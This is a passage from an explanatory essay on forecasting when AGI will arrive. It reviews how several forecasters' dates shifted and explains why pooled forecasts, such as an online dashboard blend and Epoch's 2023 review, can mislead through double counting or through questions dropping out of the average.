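The AI Futures Project combines some strengths of each group: it has a former insider, a forecaster with an excellent record and a public model that others can check. But its dates have shifted a lot. In April 2026, Kokotajlo's median for AI that can replace a company's programmers moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's moved from early 2032 to mid-2030. By November, both expected that in 2027 AI would replace the company's researchers as well. Mowshowitz agrees with the direction of these revisions but puts the chance of that happening in 2027 at somewhat under 50%.

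### Published combinations

Goodheart Labs, a forecasting group, runs an online dashboard that combines AGI forecasts from Metaculus, Manifold and Kalshi into one date. A single date is convenient but hard to interpret, because the forecasts are for different events. For example, the midpoint between Metaculus' medians for weak and general AI is April 2029, which isn't the median for either. Including a market on what OpenAI will announce makes the combined date even harder to interpret.

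A blend of this kind can also jump when the remaining forecasts haven't changed. If Metaculus decided that a system had met the weak AGI conditions, that question would presumably drop out of the average. In the two-question example, the date would move from April 2029 to November 2030, so AGI would appear further away because a system had met one set of conditions for it.

Epoch's 2023 review of AGI timelines handled this better by separating model-based forecasts from judgment-based ones. Epoch combined the forecasts within each category according to how much its staff trusted each one, so the totals also reflect the staff's own judgment. The review already includes Samotsvety's forecast, so a reader who averages its totals with Samotsvety's date counts Samotsvety twice. The pooling method made a smaller difference. David Atkinson's way of combining the Samotsvety forecasts lowered the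 chance of AGI by 2030 only from 31% to 28%.

Benjamin Todd's review for 80,000 Hours covers company leaders, AI researchers, Metaculus, the XPT superforecasters and Samotsvety. He gives some weight to each, without using a formula, and concludes that experts consider AGI before 2030 a realistic possibility but that many expect it much later. His conclusion is vague, since it fits any probability from perhaps 10% to 50%, but no reasonable change in the weights or the pooling formula would overturn it.

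A single pooled number also hides whether the groups agree. A figure of 25% could come from two groups that both say 25%, or from one at 45% and another at 5%. Examining the groups' reasons would be worth a lot of effort in the second case, because learning which group was right would move a reader's estimate by 20 points, whereas in the first case it would stay at 25%.
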